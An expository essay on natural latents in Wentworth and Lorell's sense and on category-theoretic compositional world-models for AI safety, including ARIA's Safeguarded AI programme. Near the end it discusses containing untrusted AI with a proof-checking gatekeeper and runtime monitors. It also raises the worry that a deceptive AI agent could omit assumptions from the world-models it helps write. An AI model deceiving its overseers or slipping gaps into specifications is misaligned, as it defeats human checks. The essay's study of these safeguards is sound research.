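A *latent* is a variable that a model uses to explain observations although nobody observes it directly, such as the bias of a coin. Given two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, a latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- *mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ);
- *redundancy*: each part alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

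Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets the mediation condition a *mediator*, and one that meets the redundancy condition a *redund*.

For an exact example, suppose a machine prints two raffle tickets with the same random number from 1 to 8, then gives each ticket its own random colour, red or blue.

| Variable | Information | Mediator | Redund |
|---|---|---|---|
| whether the number is odd | 1 bit | no | yes |
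| the number | 3 bits | yes | yes |
| the whole first ticket | 4 bits | yes | no |
| the two colours | 2 bits | no | no |

Only the number meets both conditions. It contains everything that one ticket reveals about the other, and nothing else.

Suppose a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and we flip it in two batches of 1,000. The bias is an exact mediator, because the flips are independent once we know it. But we can recover it only approximately from one batch. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time typically gives 600 heads, plus or minus about 15, so a single batch can't reliably distinguish a bias of 0.60 from one of 0.61.

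Wentworth and Lorell's worked example uses a cruder variable, the median of the first batch, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. The second batch nearly always has the same median. Knowing the second batch leaves, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median, almost all of it from coins that are close to fair.

We can compare other latents by measuring two errors in bits. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after we see one batch. The mediation error is the information the two batches still share once we know the latent. With no latent, the batches share about 3.9 bits. The values below are approximate.

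| Latent | Redundancy error | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|
| whether the bias is above 0.5 | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| the bias in steps of 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| the bias in steps of 0.01 | 2.3 | 0.01 |
| the exact bias | infinite | 0 |

Finer steps explain more of what the batches share but are harder to recover. Steps of 0.05 give errors of about 0.6 and 0.4 bits, and no evenly spaced steps bring the total much below one bit. More flips increase the information the batches share but don't reduce this minimum, so the bias becomes a better natural latent only relative to the amount of shared information.

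### When one concept is a function of another

Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Their latents may otherwise be completely different. The main theorem of *Natural Latents* is that Alice can be certain her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

Naturalness is enough because X₁ and X₂ are independent given any value of Bob's latent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Both of these equal Alice's latent, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Alice's latent therefore has a single value for each value of Bob's.

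Naturalness is necessary because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. X₁ is a mediator, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well, which is the redundancy condition.

In the raffle ticket example, Bob might remember the whole first ticket while Alice remembers only the number, so his latent determines hers. If Alice also remembered the first ticket's colour, Bob could remember the second ticket instead, and then no translation of his latent would recover the colour she remembers.

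The theorem also allows for errors. If Bob's latent has mediation error ε_med and Alice's has a redundancy error of at most ε_red for each part, then Bob's latent leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's. If Bob uses the exact bias and Alice the median of the first batch, the bound is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell leave it as an exercise to improve this bound to 0.058. The improvement follows because, once we know the bias, the second batch adds no information about the first batch's median, so the bias must predict that median at least as well as the second batch does. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

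Armstrong had hoped for theorems of this kind about changes of model. Suppose an old theory and its successor agree on two sets of observations, and the new theory's variables explain everything that connects the two sets. Then any natural latent of the old theory over those observations is a function of the new theory's variables. Physicists could in principle check this before they knew what the new theory was. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists but does not supply it.

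An earlier version of the paper used a weaker form of redundancy, in which each part gives the same information about the latent without determining it. Wentworth and Lorell call that version "mediocre" in their forum introduction to *Natural Latents*, and its guarantees were less satisfying. They announced a proof that whenever a latent of the weaker kind exists, so does one of the stricter kind. An error then turned up in a result the proof relied on, and the repairs they posted covered only part of the argument. The translation theorem does not depend on the announced proof, but without that proof we know less about how often strict natural latents exist.

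### The least mediator and the greatest redund

A reader who said they knew very little category theory suggested that minimal latents might satisfy a universal property. We can test this in a category whose objects are variables and which has one arrow A → B whenever B is a function of A. There is at most one arrow from any variable to another, as in the divisibility category, and two variables are isomorphic when each is a function of the other.

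In the exact case, the translation argument gives a natural latent two properties:

- every mediator has an arrow to it, so it is the least informative mediator;
- it has an arrow to every redund, so it is the most informative redund.

In categorical terms, a natural latent is a terminal object among the mediators and an initial object among the redunds, meaning that it has exactly one arrow to each redund. Uniqueness follows by the usual argument, so if Alice and Bob both have natural latents, each latent is a function of the other. *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs*, a forum post, calls this a "universal-property-flavored proof".

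A mediator that is a function of every other mediator is a function of X₁ and of X₂, so it must be a natural latent. But a most informative redund can exist without being a mediator. Divisibility helps to explain why. If X₁ and X₂ correspond to 12 and 18, the pair (X₁, X₂) corresponds to their product, the least common multiple 36. The most informative redund corresponds to their *coproduct*, the greatest common divisor 6. A coproduct is defined like a product but with all the arrows reversed, and that definition doesn't require X₁ and X₂ to be independent given the redund.

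Another reader, a category theorist, had proposed that a minimal latent is a product of the observed parts, in a category whose arrows can be random. If the arrows are functions, the product of the two tickets is the pair of tickets, which includes both colours, and the shared number is the coproduct.

For the coin, the most informative redund is a constant. Any result of the first batch can occur with any result of the second, so f₁(X₁) can always equal f₂(X₂) only if both functions are constant. A constant explains none of the 3.9 bits the batches share, so they have no exact natural latent. An exact one exists only if the parts obey a strict constraint, such as two tickets always having the same number, and are otherwise independent.

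Wentworth had complained that applied category theorists formalise things and then do little with them, and the same complaint could be made about the universal property. It explains why the least mediator and the greatest redund coincide, and connects them with a familiar fact about integers. But we can prove uniqueness in one line without it, and the important step, the argument about independence, comes from probability theory.

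Approximation doesn't fit well into the category. If each arrow allows up to 0.1 bits of uncertainty, composing two may leave 0.2 bits, which is over the limit, so the composite may not be an arrow. We could instead label each arrow with its error, as with Armstrong's L, but a universal property would then pick out a group of nearly equivalent latents rather than a single one up to isomorphism.

The forum post on redunds and mediators tracks such errors. It proves that if there is a mediator that every other mediator determines to within ε bits, then every other mediator determines the lowest-entropy mediator to within 2ε bits. This is useful because searching for the lowest-entropy mediator is easier than comparing a candidate with every possible mediator.

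The universal property also gives no reason to expect natural latents in the physical world. That reason has to come from physics, which also determines which variable satisfies the definition. In a gas at equilibrium, collisions have evened out the temperature, so any sizeable chunk is enough to estimate it, and chaos has wiped out most other connections between distant chunks. In a simple model of a magnet, distant regions are independent if neighbouring atoms influence one another weakly, so a constant is a natural latent. If the influence is stronger, most atoms line up, and their common direction becomes the natural latent.

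### Dogs, doughnuts and the choice of parts

One reader objected that many everyday concepts are not redundant. A single atom gives almost no evidence about whether it belongs to a dog or a cat. The information is *synergistic*, meaning that it can be found only in many atoms together. In the simplest case, two people each toss a fair coin, and the latent is whether the results match. Neither result alone gives any evidence of whether they match.

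The reply accepted the objection and called it an active research topic. We could instead require that most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms be enough to recognise the dog. But this allows artificial codes in which any 2% of the parts reveal a message and any smaller number reveal nothing. The reply suggested that limiting the size of the parts might exclude these codes, on the grounds that they need enormous parts. That seems unlikely to work, because Adi Shamir's 1979 secret-sharing method needs only about 20 bits per part for a million parts.

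Another option is to choose different parts. "Dog" is redundant over the frames of a film, since each frame is enough to recognise the animal. But then the result depends on how we divide up the world, and the translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob divide it the same way.

Even a small change in how we divide a system into variables can affect whether it has a natural latent. Suppose three large boxes of doughnuts share an unknown mix of sizes, while only the first two share an unknown mix of flavours. The mix of sizes is not a mediator, because the first two boxes still give information about each other's flavours. The mix of flavours in those boxes is not a redund, because we cannot learn it from the third box. So the three boxes have no natural latent. If we treat size and flavour as separate variables, the mix of sizes becomes a natural latent for the size variables. A reader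 who proposed this fix also warned that almost everything in the world is slightly correlated, so with enough freedom to split variables we could find a latent for nearly any collection of objects.

Defenders reply that space and time limit how an agent can sensibly divide the world. An embedded agent's sensors and motors occupy particular places, so it has reason to divide the world into local regions, and many such divisions give the same latent. This works well for a gas, though someone still has to choose chunks that are large enough to measure and far enough apart to be independent. One critic argues that even this best case depends on such choices by the observer, so the physics alone doesn't determine the natural abstractions.

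There may also be too many natural latents for any agent to learn them all. Dogs in general have one, and grey dogs with three legs might too. The response is that some latents are natural over much larger regions of the world than others, which gives a way to rank them. But the theorem does not show that an agent will learn the highest-ranked ones.

Finally, like Wentworth's first definition of abstraction, the theorem does not account for computation. If Bob's latent were an encrypted copy of the first raffle ticket, Alice's number would still be a function of it, but she might never be able to compute that function.

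## Systems built from parts: compositional world-models for AI safety

The theorem about natural latents assumes that Alice and Bob already divide the world into the same parts. Engineers choose the parts themselves and then have to work out what the assembled system will do. Applied category theorists have long studied how to do this, and some of them now work on it with AI safety researchers. They want to combine smaller models into a model of a larger system, such as a power grid, that is precise enough for a computer to check whether an AI's plan is safe in that model.

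### From a summit to a research programme

The collaboration grew out of exchanges between the Topos Institute in Berkeley and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does mathematical research on AI safety. These led to the online summit of May 2021, where Wentworth and Armstrong spoke. Hirsh noticed there that when someone from AI safety asked how to build, say, a truthful AI, a category theorist would often start analyzing the concept of truth instead of answering. Several of the category theorists' talks were about open systems, which keep interacting with their surroundings. Baez's example was a mobile phone, which receives inputs all the time, while a Turing machine gets one input at the start.

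Before the summit, the organisers shared a recorded conversation about where category theory might help AI safety. One of the speakers was David Dalrymple, a software engineer who also writes as "davidad". Two years later, davidad and Lynch (2023) proposed a plan in *Towards a Research Program on Compositional World-Modeling*. They start from decisions, such as which policies to adopt in a pandemic. The decision-maker needs to know

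Pr(Q(x(t)) | o, do a),

the probability that the future course of events x(t) satisfies some condition Q, given the observations o and the action a. For a pandemic, Q might be "the hospitals never fill up".

A world-model for AI safety has to combine models from several sciences. Some describe continuous change, and others describe change in steps. Some include random events, and some include events whose probabilities we don't know, such as a chess opponent's next move. Often the best existing model is a very long program, and nobody can say what it will do with inputs it has never run on. davidad and Lynch want every model to have an exact mathematical definition, so that machine learning can search for approximate answers and people can compare those answers with the definition. They don't claim that category theory will solve the equations.

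They borrow their test of success from the mathematician David Jaz Myers, who holds that a theory of systems must define what a system is, how to compare systems and how to compose them. They conjecture that one such theory covers differential equations with random drift and sudden jumps, another covers Pearl's causal models, and a single theory can cover both. They expected the programme to provide decades of work.

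### Two tanks and a pipe

After the Mathematical Boundaries Workshop of April 2024, where Virgo spoke about regulators, Topos Institute published a set of definitions based on Myers's theory:

- an *interface* t is what a system exposes to the rest of the world;
- the systems with interface t are the objects of a category, Sys(t);
- an *interaction* φ is a way to wire systems with interfaces s₁, ..., sₙ into one system with interface t;
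- Sys(φ) is the functor that takes the separate systems to the combined one.

Two water tanks illustrate these definitions. Each has vertical sides and a floor of one square metre. Its interface consists of its water level h, which other systems can read, and its net inflow q, which other systems set. The tank's own rule is dh/dt = q, so a net inflow of 0.2 cubic metres a minute raises the level by 0.2 metres a minute.

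The interaction is a pipe between the bottoms of the tanks, which carries 0.1(h₁ − h₂) cubic metres a minute from the first to the second. The combined system is

dh₁/dt = −0.1(h₁ − h₂) and dh₂/dt = 0.1(h₁ − h₂).

If the levels start at 3 metres and 1 metre, the difference between them shrinks by a fifth of its current size per minute, and both levels approach 2 metres.

Neither tank's rule refers to the other tank, so we can replace one of them with a tank of a different shape without changing the pipe. We can also add a third tank. Joining the first two and then attaching the third gives the same equations as joining all three at once, which is what it means for Sys to preserve composition.

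Behaviours compose in the same way. A behaviour of a single tank is a history of its level and inflow that obeys the tank's rule. A behaviour of the two connected tanks is one behaviour from each, with inflows that match what the pipe carries. So the assignment of behaviours is also a functor, which sends each interface to the histories possible there and each wiring to the operation of keeping the combinations that fit.

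davidad and Lynch hope to relate very different kinds of model by translating them all into behaviours. They point out that this is harder with probabilities. Joining two random tanks means keeping only the cases in which their models agree exactly about a flow. Since an exact value of a continuous quantity usually has probability zero, it isn't obvious how to rescale what is left.

### Two kinds of arrow

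We can get from one system to another by joining tanks or by simplifying a tank, and a *double category* has a separate kind of arrow for each. We can draw one kind horizontally and the other vertically, and the category also contains squares, which relate the two.

In *Category-theoretic systems theory*, Corfield (2025) gives a double category whose objects are sets, with functions as vertical arrows and relations as horizontal arrows. Given functions f and g, there is a square from a relation R to a relation S if S holds between f(x) and g(y) whenever R holds between x and y. For example, let R relate two airports if a direct flight connects them, let S relate two countries if a direct flight connects them, and let f and g send each airport to its country. A direct flight from Toronto to Paris is also one from Canada to France, and the same reasoning applies to every direct flight, so there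 is a square from R to S.

In Myers's *double categorical systems theory*, wirings are one kind of arrow and maps are the other. Suppose a detailed model of each tank also tracks water temperature. The map to the plain model drops the temperature. As in the pot of water example, the map must respect the dynamics, so the same inflow must change the water level the same way in both models.

```
  two detailed tanks ---- join ---> detailed pair
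          |                               |
   drop temperatures               drop temperatures
          v                               v
   two plain tanks ------ join ----> plain pair
```

Because Sys(φ) is a functor, it acts on maps as well as on systems. If we have a map for each tank, we get a map for the pair without checking it separately, which saves work in a model with thousands of parts. A map can also change the interface, for instance by converting metres to centimetres. A square then relates the pipe in one set of units to the pipe in the other.

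The guarantee depends on the interface. If the tanks contain a thick oil that flows faster when warm, the flow through the pipe depends on temperature too. The interface must then include temperature, and a map that drops it is no longer compatible with the pipe.

### "Is 1 joined to 3?"

Safety questions are often not maps of this kind. Suppose the second tank is 1.5 metres tall with the water at 1 metre, and the first tank is tall enough to hold its own water. Neither tank overflows on its own, but after we open the pipe, the second overflows in about three and a half minutes. We can't work this out from the answers to "does it overflow?" for each tank separately.

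Fong and Spivak call such failures *generative effects*, and the simplest example has three points. System A joins 1 to 2, and system B joins 2 to 3. The observation Φ is the answer to "is 1 joined to 3?", which is "no" for A and for B but "yes" for the two together. For example, 1 could be the internet, 2 an office network and 3 the controller of a water pump. If one contractor builds A and another builds B, they can each truthfully report that they did not connect the pump to the internet, even though the combined system connects them.

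No cleverer rule for combining the answers would help. Compare A with an empty system that joins nothing:

| System | Is 1 joined to 3? | And after adding B? |
|---|---|---|
| empty | no | no |
| A | no | yes |

No rule works here, because it would have to turn the same pair of answers, "no" and "no", into "no" in the first row and "yes" in the second. The mean energy of two molecules failed for the same reason. For an observation to compose exactly, any two systems that look alike must still look alike after we join the same third system to both.

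We can repair the observation by recording which of the three points are joined to which. There are five possible records, and we can combine any two by following the connections. We can drop point 2 from the record only when nothing else will attach to it. With ten points where other systems might attach, there are 115,975 possible records. A computer can store one of these in 17 bits, but for tanks the equivalent record is a whole history of levels and flows. Abstraction therefore conflicts with composition, because the modeller wants to simplify each part before knowing what it will be joined to.

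Category theory has a weaker notion of functor for observations like Φ. An ordinary functor satisfies the equation F(f ; g) = F(f) ; F(g). A *lax functor* needs only an arrow from F(f) ; F(g) to F(f ; g), and an *oplax functor* has the arrow the other way round. If we count "no" as less than "yes" and let arrows mean "at most", then Φ is lax:

(Φ(A) or Φ(B)) ≤ Φ(A and B together).

So if either part connects 1 to 3, the whole does too. If neither part does, the inequality leaves open whether the whole does, and this is the case that matters for the pump. The lax functor shows that combining systems can create a connection but can't destroy one. It doesn't show when a new connection appears, and the information needed to work that out is already lost.

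Grouping airports by country produces the opposite error. Canada has a flight to France and France has one to Tunisia, so the country-level description contains a one-stop route from Canada to Tunisia. But the first flight may land in Paris and the second may leave from Nice, in which case they don't connect. Passing from airports to countries is oplax, since it can add false routes but never lose a real one, so if the country-level description contains no route, there is none. A safety argument can use a summary with this kind of error. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes a similar aim for the British programme that now pays for much of this work, to "soundly over approximate" the systems it models.

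The tanks have a summary like this. Let E = h²/2 for each tank, which is the energy of its water up to a constant factor. The tank's rule gives dE/dt = hq, and both h and q are part of the interface. Adding the two tanks gives

h₁q₁ + h₂q₂ = −0.1(h₁ − h₂)²,

which is never positive, so the total energy never rises. It starts at 4.5 + 0.5 = 5, and so neither level can ever exceed √10, or about 3.16 metres. This proves that two tanks 3.2 metres tall are safe. It does not prove that the second tank would be safe at 2.5 metres, although it would be, because its level never passes 2 metres.

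Engineers call a quantity of this general kind a *Lyapunov function*. It can be hard to find but is usually much easier to check, so finding one is a good task for an untrusted AI. Capucci and Myers wrote a paper in 2026 on combining Lyapunov functions when each part relies on assumptions about the others. Ammann lists it in *Safeguarded AI* among the works that ground or extend the programme.

### Safeguarded AI and its change of direction

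That programme is Safeguarded AI, for which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has set aside £59 million. Dalrymple designed it and became its first director. A proposal by Myers, Lynch and Sophie Libkind won a grant from it. According to *Category Theorists in AI* (Baez, 2025), this is how the Topos Institute got a second branch in the UK.

The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper". A powerful AI would work inside a closed system on a precisely stated problem, such as designing a controller for the valve between the tanks and proving that neither tank overflows in the agreed model. The gatekeeper would release the design only if the proof passed. ARIA hoped that successful examples would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

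The plan changed in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that each new frontier model had been more capable than he expected. The programme had been about to spend £18 million on a team to train specialised AI for its workflow, but he now thought many of the necessary skills would soon appear anyway, so the money went to the mathematical tools instead. ARIA later dropped a planned call for applications to physical systems such as energy grids, and made cybersecurity the main application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann adds that an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

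The theoretical work narrowed too. Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on Baez's blog, reports that all but a few teams of category theorists had left the main project and could work on what they liked. Baez heard this second-hand and apologised in advance for errors. The remaining work consisted of software for programming with categorical concepts, a newer version of Myers's theory called the *double operadic theory of systems*, and some example applications. Myers, Libkind, Matteo Capucci and others were to write a 300-page account of this work by September 2026. ARIA lists the projects led by Myers and Capucci as active and several other theory projects as closed.

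Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, had succeeded Dalrymple as director by April 2026, and he stayed on as an adviser. The programme ends in late 2027. In her thesis of May 2026, Ammann keeps what she calls a bet on "categorical and diagrammatic foundations". Circuits, Petri nets and many other notations are diagrams of objects related by rules, so one underlying language might represent them all. She compares the most ambitious version to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the basis of the database language SQL, except that the heaviest users would be AI agents.

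### What they have built

The most visible product is CatColab, a web program from the Topos Institute in which people build models together by drawing diagrams. The institute's *CatColab 0.2* (2025) describes how a user can draw a system of partial differential equations, send it to a solver called Decapodes and get back an animation of the solution. An older library, AlgebraicDynamics.jl, composes dynamical systems by wiring them together, as the institute's *Collaborative Modelling* explains.

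CatColab joins models by letting them share a variable. Libkind presented this method at the 2021 summit alongside the other method, which connects one system's outputs to another's inputs. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026) added sharing for *stock-flow diagrams*, the last type of model in the program to lack it. These diagrams have a box for each quantity and an arrow for each flow between quantities. For example, two colleagues could each draw a pipe leading to the same tank and then merge their drawings at that tank.

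In the CatColab design note *0001 Set-theoretic models of double theories*, Patterson (2026) writes that many scientific models, including stock-flow diagrams and systems of differential equations, "cannot be usefully seen as categories in the small". The tank example suggests why. If a pipe runs from tank 1 to tank 2 and another from tank 2 to tank 3, a category would require a composite arrow from 1 to 3, but no such pipe exists. Patterson proposes treating these models as sets with some structure and reserving category theory for the level above, to describe types of model and the translations between them. The 2019 blog post was therefore too optimistic in equating the rules of modelling with the rules of a category.

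Evidence from realistic systems is thin. ARIA's main example is a team studying drug companies' supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and is now working with industrial partners. ARIA's account of the project does not mention a proved guarantee. The best evidence that proofs can protect real machines comes from HACMS, an earlier American military programme. Its verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a manned helicopter. But the kernel's proof did not use categorical systems theory. Ammann also notes that proof effort has historically scaled badly with system size, though she expects AI to change this.

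### Can anyone specify the world?

In *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025), Baez describes "profoundly mixed emotions" about the programme. It uses mathematics he helped develop for modelling epidemics, and he worries about what else people will do with it. Capucci replied that category theorists work too abstractly for anyone to rule out harmful uses, so they should encourage good ones. He sees the project as the next generation of control theory, useful for balancing electricity grids, and says much of it combines existing methods.

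Another commenter doubted that checking an AI's output against a world-model gives enough control, because neural networks can be deceptive. On this view, safety needs a theory of what happens inside them. Baez replied that Dalrymple is trying to design the box and deliberately assumes nothing about what is in it. This is a good answer for the proofs, since a deceptive AI gains nothing by submitting a false proof to a sound checker. Dalrymple also doubts that a theory of the networks themselves will be ready. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* quotes him as saying that the science of making AI systems reliable is unlikely to arrive in time, so the next best thing is to control the damage.

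The reply is weaker for the world-model itself. The energy argument proves that the tanks are safe if the pipe is the only way for water to get in or out. If they stand outdoors, a week of rain can flood the yard even though the proof is valid. Ammann accepts that as proof-checking improves, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to inspect. But she also wants AI agents to help write the models, and an untrustworthy agent could leave out the rain. She lists the reliability of these agents among the programme's open questions.

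Her remedies include tools to search for hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and monitors that compare measurements with the model while the system runs. A monitor would detect the tank levels rising faster than the inflow allows, perhaps early enough to open a drain. It would help less if the first departure from the model caused the damage.

The move to cybersecurity makes the problem easier. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure. People designed the network and the software, so they can list most of the parts and connections, though an attacker may still find a connection that nobody listed. No such list exists for a pandemic, one of the cases that Dalrymple and Lynch wanted to model in 2023.
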